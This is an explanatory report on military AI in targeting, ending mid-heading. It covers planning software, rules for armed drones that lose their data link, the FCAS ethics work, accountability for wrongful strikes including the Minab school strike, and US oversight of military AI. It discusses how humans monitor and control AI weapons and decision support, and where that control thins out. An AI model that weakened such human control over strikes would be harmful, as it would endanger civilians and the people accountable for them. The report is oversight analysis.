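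In DASH 2, the software had proposed an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would have blocked its view. DASH 3 did not fully simulate weather, and organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the programs had learned to take clouds into account.

Someone also has to check the options. If a proper check takes two minutes, ten options take 20 minutes, which is longer than people in DASH 2 needed to write three plans that they already understood. Three hundred options would take ten hours. The software saves time only if staff limit their checks to the few options it ranks highest, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of options.

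A usable plan may still miss the commander's purpose. Bombing missile batteries on the coast might be a tactically valid way to protect the drifting ship, but it could start the wider war that the commander wants to avoid. Both the people and the software received the commander's intent in writing, but the share of their options that were "viable and tactically valid" doesn't measure how well those options served it.

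Some plans include operations that the officer reviewing them has no authority to order. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports that air battle managers may not order operations in space or cyberspace, although the Air Force wants software that combines air, space and cyber operations. If a plan includes satellite jamming, another command must approve it first, so a plan that software wrote in seconds may wait an hour.

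None of the six companies' programs was ready for operational use in January 2026, according to Breaking Defense, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps to an executable plan. After a larger experiment in May, Ohlund again reported much faster decisions, though his team was still analysing the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). For now, the software works like a quick junior staff officer, drafting courses of action for a commander who delegates nothing until an order goes out.

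### Ninety seconds without contact

An AI pilot can't always wait for an order. Australia's government wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, so a pilot may soon have to supervise several at once. Suppose a pilot supervising four armed uncrewed aircraft has approved an attack by one of them on a mobile radar. That aircraft is 15 km from its bomb-release point when its data link fails for 90 seconds. Flying at 250 metres a second on its present course, it reaches that point after 60 seconds and is 7.5 km past it when contact returns.

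The commander must choose a rule for this situation before take-off. Under "return", the aircraft turns back at once. A half-circle turn at twice the force of gravity takes about 46 seconds, and in the remaining 44 the aircraft flies 11 km towards home. To resume the attack, it must turn again and cover 26 km, so it reaches the release point three minutes late. Under this rule, no bomb falls without a pilot watching, but the enemy can send aircraft home with a short burst of jamming. The returning aircraft also flies towards its own side's air defences with live weapons and no working link.

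Under "continue without weapons", the aircraft keeps flying its route and recording, but its weapons stay locked. When contact returns, the pilot gets a fresh picture of the radar and can approve the attack again. By then the radar may have moved, and the aircraft may have flown over air defences that it wasn't allowed to attack. It would help if the aircraft circled at a safe distance from the target instead of flying past it.

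Under the "complete the approved attack" rule, the bomb leaves the aircraft one minute after the pilot last saw the target. If the bomb glides for another minute, a bus travelling at 50 km/h can cover almost 1.7 km before impact and reach the radar from well outside the area the pilot last saw. A pilot who expects to keep watching may approve an attack sooner, assuming there will still be time to stop it. Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody can recall a shell either, but a crew that fires one knows this and can check more beforehand.

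An air force could estimate how many sound attacks the third rule would delay or lose by counting how often pilots with a working link cancel an approved attack in its last minutes. If they cancel one in 50, and links fail during 200 attacks, a pilot would have stopped about four of them. Locking the weapons would prevent those four but delay or lose the other 196.

For ground targets, the best default seems to be for the aircraft to continue for a few minutes without using weapons and then return. A pilot could make an exception in advance for a particular fixed target far from civilians, with an expiry time. The exception should lapse if the target has moved, because the software would have to find it again, which comes close to selecting a target itself.

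Air combat is harder because the gap to an enemy fighter approaching head-on at the same speed shrinks by 45 km in 90 seconds, and an aircraft that can neither turn away nor shoot will probably be lost. A commander could reasonably let the aircraft fire at a fighter that the pilot has already approved as a target, provided its sensors have tracked that fighter continuously.

Any fixed rule for what an aircraft does when it loses its link is better than none, because the pilot then knows where to look for it. Without one, the aircraft could be anywhere within a circle of almost 1,600 square kilometres. The pilot also has three other aircraft to supervise. If each sends a request every two minutes and a proper check takes 20 seconds, these checks take up half of the 90-second outage. When the link returns, the missing aircraft's weapons should therefore stay locked until the pilot has had time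 to check its new position and surroundings.

### How FCAS tried to design for ethics

Engineers on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European fighter programme, had listed lost data links among their unsolved problems several years earlier. Germany and France, later joined by Spain, planned FCAS as a crewed fighter with uncrewed "remote carriers", connected by a network called the "combat cloud". In 2019, engineers, German officials, academics, campaign groups and churches began to debate its ethics. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up a forum for the debate. The forum's members wanted to turn ethical demands into technical requirements while the design could still change, an approach they call "ethics by design".

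*The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, by nine Airbus engineers (Azzano, Boria and colleagues), identifies eight uses of AI in FCAS, from mission planning to maintenance. It also examines target recognition using a checklist for trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the European Commission, applying two of its seven headings, transparency and accountability. About 90 per cent of the questions fully applied. The civilian checklist is therefore relevant to a weapon programme, though this result does not show that the design satisfies it.

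The engineers also couldn't sort the eight uses neatly into acceptable and unacceptable ones, because the uses depend on one another. For example, a program that only maps the situation can determine what the aiming software treats as a threat. The engineers concluded that human control has to be built in at the main design points. Their list of open questions is probably the most practical result, since it includes cases that a contract has to settle, such as lost links, how to recover an armed aircraft, and what to do about a target that appears unexpectedly.

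Fraunhofer contributed a demonstrator in which soldiers would use AI in the targeting cycle under realistic stress. Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, proposes two kinds of functions to help them. "Reflective" functions check the system's own output for faults, such as detections of objects that do not exist. "Normative" functions apply rules of engagement that engineers have translated into a form software can process. Testers could add false targets to the exercise to measure whether these functions help soldiers catch more of them.

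Koch accepts that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may sometimes be justified or even necessary, as long as a distinct "somebody" is always responsible. This preserves the superior's duty to answer for the result, which is the most important part of delegation in law. He also wants human decision-makers always to have full superiority of information and options for action. No design can give the pilot that superiority during the 90 seconds without contact, so the demand is useful mainly as a warning to decide beforehand what the aircraft may do in that time.

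The joint fighter for which they did this work was dropped by Germany and France in June 2026, as Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed industrial partners who could not agree, and said that the project had begun with too much "ideological superstructure" and too little attention to contracts, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*. He was explaining disputes between Airbus and the French company Dassault over leadership, the division of work and intellectual property, so the remark was probably not aimed at the ethics forum.

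France is now developing its own fighter for conventional missions from 2040 and expects to keep working with Germany on the combat cloud, according to UA.News' *France to develop Rafale successor independently after FCAS closure*. Germany wants to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme or back an Airbus-led project for the early 2040s, according to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026).

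The combat cloud needs the ethics work at least as much as the fighter did, because the cloud's software will combine sensor data and pass targets between aircraft. Germany could also write the forum's open questions into its next fighter contract. It will need answers much sooner if it buys Helsing's CA-1, because the company wants the strike version in service in 2029, according to Taylor.

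## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Koch demands that a distinct "somebody" always be responsible for an automated weapon, but this leaves open what that person has to answer for. A prosecutor looks for a guilty individual, while the victims' families may care more about an admission and compensation. These aims require different evidence, so a state may have to pay compensation for a strike even if no court could convict anyone for it.

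### Four kinds of accountability

Criminal guilt is personal. To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused took part in the attack, that the victims were civilians, and that the accused had the required state of mind. An officer who sincerely believed that a school was a barracks did not intend to attack a school. Courts differ on whether recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, is enough to convict. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it in the *Galić* case, but most lawyers read the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court as requiring more. National military law also has lesser offences. An American officer who neglects a duty he knew or should have known about can be guilty of dereliction of duty without committing a war crime.

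Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit. The prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A commander who orders an unlawful strike is liable directly, not under this doctrine. The doctrine requires a crime by a human subordinate, so it doesn't apply if the subordinates made an honest mistake or only the software failed.

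A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. A claimant has to show that the state's forces carried out the strike and that it broke an international obligation, such as the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target. The state then owes reparation, which can be rebuilding, money or a formal acknowledgement. Few courts can hear such claims, and states often pay without admitting legal liability. The United States did this in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988.

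The duty to explain and correct applies even without proof of fault. International law obliges states to investigate suspected war crimes, and many armed forces have promised in their policies to examine other civilian deaths too. To fulfil this duty, a force has to reconstruct what happened and why, tell the survivors and the public, and show that it has fixed the cause.

A wrongful strike can lead to some of these kinds of accountability without the others. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within seven months, the Pentagon published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages and disciplined 16 people. It brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

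### Whether autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame

Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons make it impossible to blame anyone fairly. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about learning machines in general. He started from the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control how it will behave. If the machine changes its own rules as it learns, its makers and users lose that knowledge and control, and nobody is responsible for some of what it does. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), which runs roughly like this:

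1. A force may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. For an autonomous weapon, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sends it and the machine itself.
3. It is unfair to blame designers who warned that the weapon might choose wrong targets, because they don't control its choices.
4. It is unfair to blame the commander, who can't predict or control those choices either.
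5. It is pointless to blame the machine, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
6. So no force may use autonomous weapons.

The premise about the commander is the weakest. The owner of a dog that bites is responsible for letting it loose in a playground, even though nobody can predict which child it will bite. Similarly, if tests show that a drone picks a wrong target once in 50 launches, a commander who orders 100 launches knowingly takes an 87 per cent risk of at least one wrong target and has to justify it. Matthias's description of a machine that keeps learning also fits few current weapons, since suppliers usually retrain a model between versions and a force can test each version before using it.

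If the supplier hid a weakness or the testers skipped a test, they are to blame. But a drone may still hit a bus even though everyone tested honestly and chose carefully. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare such weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand all but the rarest floods, and if one of those floods destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. On this view, Sparrow's first premise is false, because a force can fight justly even if some accidental deaths are nobody's fault.

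Sparrow thinks that accepting responsibility for a death is part of the minimum respect that fighters owe each other, but a state can show that respect by acknowledging the death, paying compensation and explaining the error. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. That officer could reasonably lose a command over a mistake, but no fair court would convict someone of a crime just for having agreed to take the blame.

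Sparrow's argument therefore shows that criminal law will sometimes find nobody guilty, which can also happen when an ordinary shell malfunctions. That doesn't make autonomous weapons always wrong. There is hardly any responsibility gap at Zaporizhzhia, because whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station is responsible for an explosion there, whichever tank the software picked.

### The person closest to the mistake

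Decision-support software creates almost the opposite problem, because somebody has formally approved every strike and can always be blamed for it, even if they could not have known better. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

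One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel indicated only that a valve had received the signal to close. The operators took it to mean the valve was closed, and much of the early blame fell on them. An officer who approves a target can be in the same position if the screen shows an old classification as current.

The officer can fairly be judged by what a careful person would have found with the same screen, time and authority. In the example of the truck by the farm road, suppose the software linked a stranger's radio burst to the truck and gave the officer no way to see the separate reports. The officer could not have discovered the mistake, and the people who designed and bought that screen have more to answer for. But if the drone's video clearly showed a crane and the officer never opened the video, the officer was negligent.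 A superior who allowed only 20 seconds per target would share the blame. The pace doesn't entirely excuse the officer, because someone who knows that proper checks are impossible can report this or refuse to sign.

### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran shows how hard it can be to apply this test from outside. US forces used Maven with Claude, although Anthropic and the Pentagon were by then disputing contractual limits on the model's use. NDTV reports US Central Command figures of about 1,000 targets on the opening day, 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 in all by April. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) dates the 13,000th target to about one month into the war. That averages roughly 430 a day, less than half the number on the first day.

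Israel, which fought alongside the United States, had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both countries' militaries were using Maven.

None of these counts includes an error rate. Even a 1 percent error rate would mean that 130 American targets were wrong. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. That may well be true, but a system that works as programmed will still produce a wrong target if the record it relies on is wrong.

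### What happened at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school is next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

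President Trump first blamed Iran, later said he didn't know who was responsible, and in June said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. The evidence for an American strike is strong. Experts identified what appears to be a US Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of the attack, according to The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Officials also told several news organisations that the Pentagon's inquiry pointed to US forces.

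Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base as a single compound, but by 2016 a fence and a separate entrance divided them. By 2018 commercial images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The same article, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, reports that a US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the database. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the school.

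Central Command took its coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to two people MontanaSports cites on the preliminary findings. In July, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had contained alerts that some records needed rechecking, and that commanders had set the alerts aside to move quickly. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first, leaving fixed sites until last.

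That order of work made sense for intelligence collection, because a mobile launcher can disappear within minutes, but it was a poor reason to bomb the fixed sites before anyone had rechecked them. A naval compound would still have been there the next day, and the United States had chosen when to start the war. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told The Intercept (2026) that targeting staff often receive old images, but these are only the start of their work. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards.

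In September, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reached the harsher conclusion that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's finding that the school building itself was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without properly verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

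The claim about a senior commander is hard to reconcile with the news accounts, which describe a fixed site on an old list. Both could be true if someone added a new tip to an old record, but the tip would then have given the staff another reason to recheck the building.

| Claim | Public evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Video, type of missile, officials' accounts, UN mission | Very likely, though the administration has not directly accepted it |
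| The target record was years out of date | Satellite images and unnamed officials in several reports | Very likely, without official confirmation |
| Commanders set aside alerts about old data | Three unnamed people who spoke to CNN | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| US intelligence placed a senior commander there | UN mission | Unclear |
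| AI selected the school | None | Unproven |

### What part AI played

The New York Times (2026) reports that investigators examined from the start whether AI was to blame. It says Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. War on the Rocks describes the combination more broadly as helping to generate and prioritise targets. Neither description establishes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab record. The site was already listed as military in the targeting database, so no model needed to discover it.

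The better-supported concern is that people expected the software to perform a check that it didn't. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had found an over-reliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and old images. According to Zee News, some Central Command staff assumed that Maven would identify old or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing indicated a fault in its software. The company later built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target.

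The reported alerts make this harder to assess. If an alert appeared on the screen and an officer dismissed it, the software worked as intended and the officer has to explain the decision. If the alert stayed in the database and Maven displayed the target without it, the approving officer could be in Elish's crumple zone, and the people who connected the two systems bear more responsibility. The public accounts don't establish which happened.

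Armed forces can misidentify a target without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases used to check for such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

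Maven's most likely contribution at Minab was therefore speed. Officials said the pace of the first day had reduced the time for checks, according to Zee News. But the software didn't force anyone to strike 1,000 targets in a day. Eighty-four reviewers could have checked them all in a day at half an hour per target, and the staff could have spread this work over the weeks before the war.

### Who could be held responsible for Minab

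For criminal guilt, the alerts would be the most important evidence. A warning that a record is old doesn't show that the building is now a school, so its weight depends on how often old records are wrong. If one site in 20 passed into civilian use each year, the invented rate used earlier for target lists, 40 of every 100 records would be wrong after ten years. An officer who knew this and still approved the strike would clearly be reckless. If the rate were one in 1,000 a year, about one ten-year-old record in 100 would be wrong, and approving a single strike might count as negligence. But a commander who approved 500 such records at once should expect about five to be wrong.

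The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk and had acted recklessly. That standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the finding concerns a state, not a named officer. Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime, which would require finding out what particular people knew.

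The International Criminal Court is unlikely to do this, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but the court could then also examine Iranian officials, whom the same UN mission accused of crimes against humanity. An American court martial is more realistic, and dereliction of duty would be easier to prove than a war crime.

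Command responsibility fits the reported facts poorly because it requires a crime by a subordinate. The alleged fault lies with senior commanders who waived checks, while their subordinates may have honestly believed they were striking a naval base. The doctrine could become relevant if investigators find that a subordinate acted recklessly and a superior covered it up.

The case for state responsibility is stronger. The approving officer may not have known about the analyst's 2019 note, which would help the officer in a criminal trial. The officer's ignorance would help the United States much less, because a state can hardly claim that it could not have known what its own intelligence staff had written down. The government could still reply that an analyst's note in one of many systems is not a confirmed finding, but checking the note against a current satellite image would have been feasible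 and taken little effort.

A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school's site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official attributed the later delay to the need to study failures that went back years. In May, the head of Central Command said that the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, unnamed sources said that Pentagon leaders intended to hold the report back until after the November elections, while the Pentagon said that the investigation was still under way.

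By early December 2026, more than nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had published no findings and announced no discipline, and members of Congress were trying to force the report's release. The Kunduz report came out in under seven months. Tracing errors back through several agencies can justify a long investigation, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish the basic facts first. After a mistaken drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted the error within three weeks.

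Even a published report might not identify who was at fault. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* describes an investigation of another attack in the same war, in which an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers. The investigators recommended no discipline, but an official explained that the investigation covered only the facts and circumstances, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry.

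### Records an investigation needs

War on the Rocks notes that investigators reviewing the 2021 Kabul strike reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. Investigators can do the same for a strike prepared with AI only if the system records what it contributed to the decision. The table lists the minimum it must record, using Minab as the example.

| Record | What to keep | What it would help to decide |
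|---|---|---|
| Data shown | Each image and record with its date, and every alert on the screen | Whether the officer could have known about the school |
| Versions | The platform, vision model and language model in use that day | Whether software caused or hid the error |
| Score and rank | Any confidence score, the threshold and the place on the list | Whether AI moved the target up or only displayed it |
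| Reviewers | The analyst, legal adviser and commander, with their tasks | Who owed which duty |
| Time taken | When each person opened the file and approved it | Whether a real check was possible |
| Reasons | Why each person approved the target or dismissed an alert | Whether the error was honest, careless or reckless |

Engineers also have to keep a working copy of each model, because its name alone is useless once the supplier has replaced it. With that copy, they can rerun the case with one fact changed, such as a current image of Minab in place of the old one, and see whether the output changes. A language model may answer the same question differently a second time, so the system should also save the original question and answer.

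At 100 megabytes per target, excluding long videos, the files for 13,000 targets would take up 1.3 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard disk. Secrecy is a stronger objection than storage, since the files could reveal sources and methods to an enemy, but cleared investigators can work with secret files and publish their conclusions without releasing the files. The unit that carried out the strike shouldn't be able to delete or edit these records.

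Detailed logs could also be used to blame the most junior person, because clicks are easier to record than a general's instruction to hurry. The records should therefore include orders about tempo, staffing and permitted shortcuts. At Minab, the order or habit that let commanders pass over the alerts may matter more than the final approval.

### What became of the civilian-harm offices

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, which began with an action plan in 2022, had about 200 specialists working to prevent such mistakes and learn from them, including some 30 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. They helped commands plan operations and assess harm afterwards. Former staff told ProPublica that the Trump administration had eliminated around 90 per cent of this work and that most commands had at most one adviser left, according to Straight Arrow News. At Central Command, officials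 cut a team of ten to one person and later refilled a handful of posts. Congress had required the Center by law, but that requirement alone did not guarantee full staffing.

CNN's report linked these cuts to the Minab strike. The link is plausible but unproven. The database was wrong before the programme began, and nobody corrected it while the programme was fully staffed. A larger team might still have insisted on fresh images before the war, or objected when commanders set the alerts aside.

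One adviser can do little at the tempo of this war. Someone reviewing 430 targets in a six-hour day would have 50 seconds for each, while a team of ten sharing the list would have more than eight minutes. The advisers' job was never to approve every target, but someone who can't sample the list properly has little chance of noticing a pattern of old records.

AI adds to the work of civilian-harm staff, because someone has to compare the software's estimates with actual deaths and report errors to its developers. In a June letter to Pentagon head Pete Hegseth, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked which civilian-harm staff were dealing with the risks of AI decision support, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had its own civilian-harm specialists to work on development, testing and fielding.

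## How parliaments, courts and defence ministries oversee military AI

In his June letter, Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon six questions. Among other things, he asked about civilian-harm staff, how the department would stop AI targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire, and how regularly it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He requested answers by 26 June 2026. But one senator can't compel a reply, and even a frank reply would achieve little if nobody on his staff could judge it or if Congress ignored a bad answer.

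Oversight, the scrutiny of armed forces by bodies outside the chain of command, has four parts. Overseers need information, such as what a system does, where a force uses it and how often it is wrong. They need the expertise to understand that information, and the power to stop or change a programme. Officials who mislead them or break the rules must also face consequences. A parliament that votes on every purchase can still approve a targeting system without knowing its error rate, and a well-informed auditor may be unable to make a ministry act.

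Defence ministries also check their own forces. This is internal control rather than oversight, because the checkers answer to the minister who wants the AI system. These checks still matter to outsiders, since a parliament cannot review test results that the ministry never collected.

### The American order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. It also ordered a review of the directive every year. As of early December, the 2023 version of the directive was still the latest available to the public.

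The memorandum gives few clues about what should change. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for consistency with a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. An annual review also makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly. The effect on human control depends on whether officials regard the directive's two rounds of senior approval as a safeguard or a barrier. In July, Just Security argued for a modest update of the definitions, which would leave those approvals unchanged.

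The memorandum's accountability section covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans, and makes commanders at every level answerable for these. It does not mention foreign civilians whom a strike might kill, although the opening section mentions AI's potential to reduce harm to them. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses even the promises about civil liberties as lip service.

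Trump also cancelled the previous administration's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. The new memorandum's general testing requirement might produce the same result, but it does not single out casualty estimates, on which proportionality judgments depend.

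Two months earlier, in April, the Pentagon had approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets, without announcing it. A Bloomberg reporter obtained the document, and NDTV published the account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a person currently initiates each action, but a move is expected to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns against relying too much on AI output. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That can be true of today's systems even if people later move from initiating actions to monitoring them.

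The document is not classified. The Pentagon simply hasn't published it, and the most recent version that the public can read dates from 2018.

### What the auditors found in the Pentagon

A Senate committee asked Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the most detailed public account of internal control over military AI in any of the countries compared here. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI to the auditors. In 2022 it set itself 64 tasks to make such uses responsible, from creating tools to naming people in charge, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

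The division that leads this work had filled three of its ten posts. A council where the services were supposed to solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during those months. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets how often it must meet.

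The auditors also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common either problem is, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, a force has to plan and fund monitoring before it fields a system if it wants to notice when the model gets worse.

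The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report had been out for only eight days. More worryingly, Pentagon officials had already told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised. The GAO can only ask Congress to overrule them, and it did suggest that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

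The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, lost even more expertise. It judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the Pentagon. Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts there in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of the remaining staff now cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they don't know. In a separate audit, GAO concluded that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued.

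### What Congress is trying to put into law

A directive is easy to change because the department that has to obey it also wrote it. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of Directive 3000.09 into law through the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text would keep the existing senior reviews and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, break off its actions and take manual control, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

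The committee also proposed a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not on using AI to choose nuclear targets. It wanted the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so the text was hardly hostile to military AI, and both Republicans and Democrats had reasons to vote for it.

If these clauses covered decision-support systems as well as weapons, the duty to keep records would give investigators of a strike like the one at Minab much of what they need. The clauses would also make the testing office that Hegseth had cut responsible for checking how systems perform against an adaptive enemy. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office would then have too few people to carry out the demanding test that Congress had written into law.

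According to the latest available reports, none of this had become law. The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*), but an attempt to start debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. The House of Representatives passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In November the Democrats won both chambers for the next Congress, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Negotiators were still working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Incident reporting probably has the best chance of surviving,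 because both versions contain some form of it.

Congress also has cruder means of oversight. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This is one of the few sanctions in the bill that would affect officials personally.

Congress's power over money is much stronger, provided Congress can use it regularly. The administration requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production in a separate package that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of such requests, including some for autonomous systems, into the annual budget. One-off funding suits a factory, but annual funding is better for a weapon whose software changes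 every few months, because legislators can ask for the latest test results before approving more money.

Sources disagree on whether the Pentagon needs a new law to create its planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes, and an internal memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the date for first operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says that a new command requires authorisation by statute. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, in the National Law Review, argues that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm its commander and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Under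 the memo, if Congress passes no law, Hegseth can delegate whatever powers he already has.

The Senate committee supports a similar command and would let it run its own operational tests. This would probably speed up testing, since the people running the trials would know the drones well. But the command's purpose would be to spread autonomous weapons, so it would have an interest in finding that they work. The independent office that could check its results has lost much of its staff.

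### Britain writes good rules but lets the ministry enforce them

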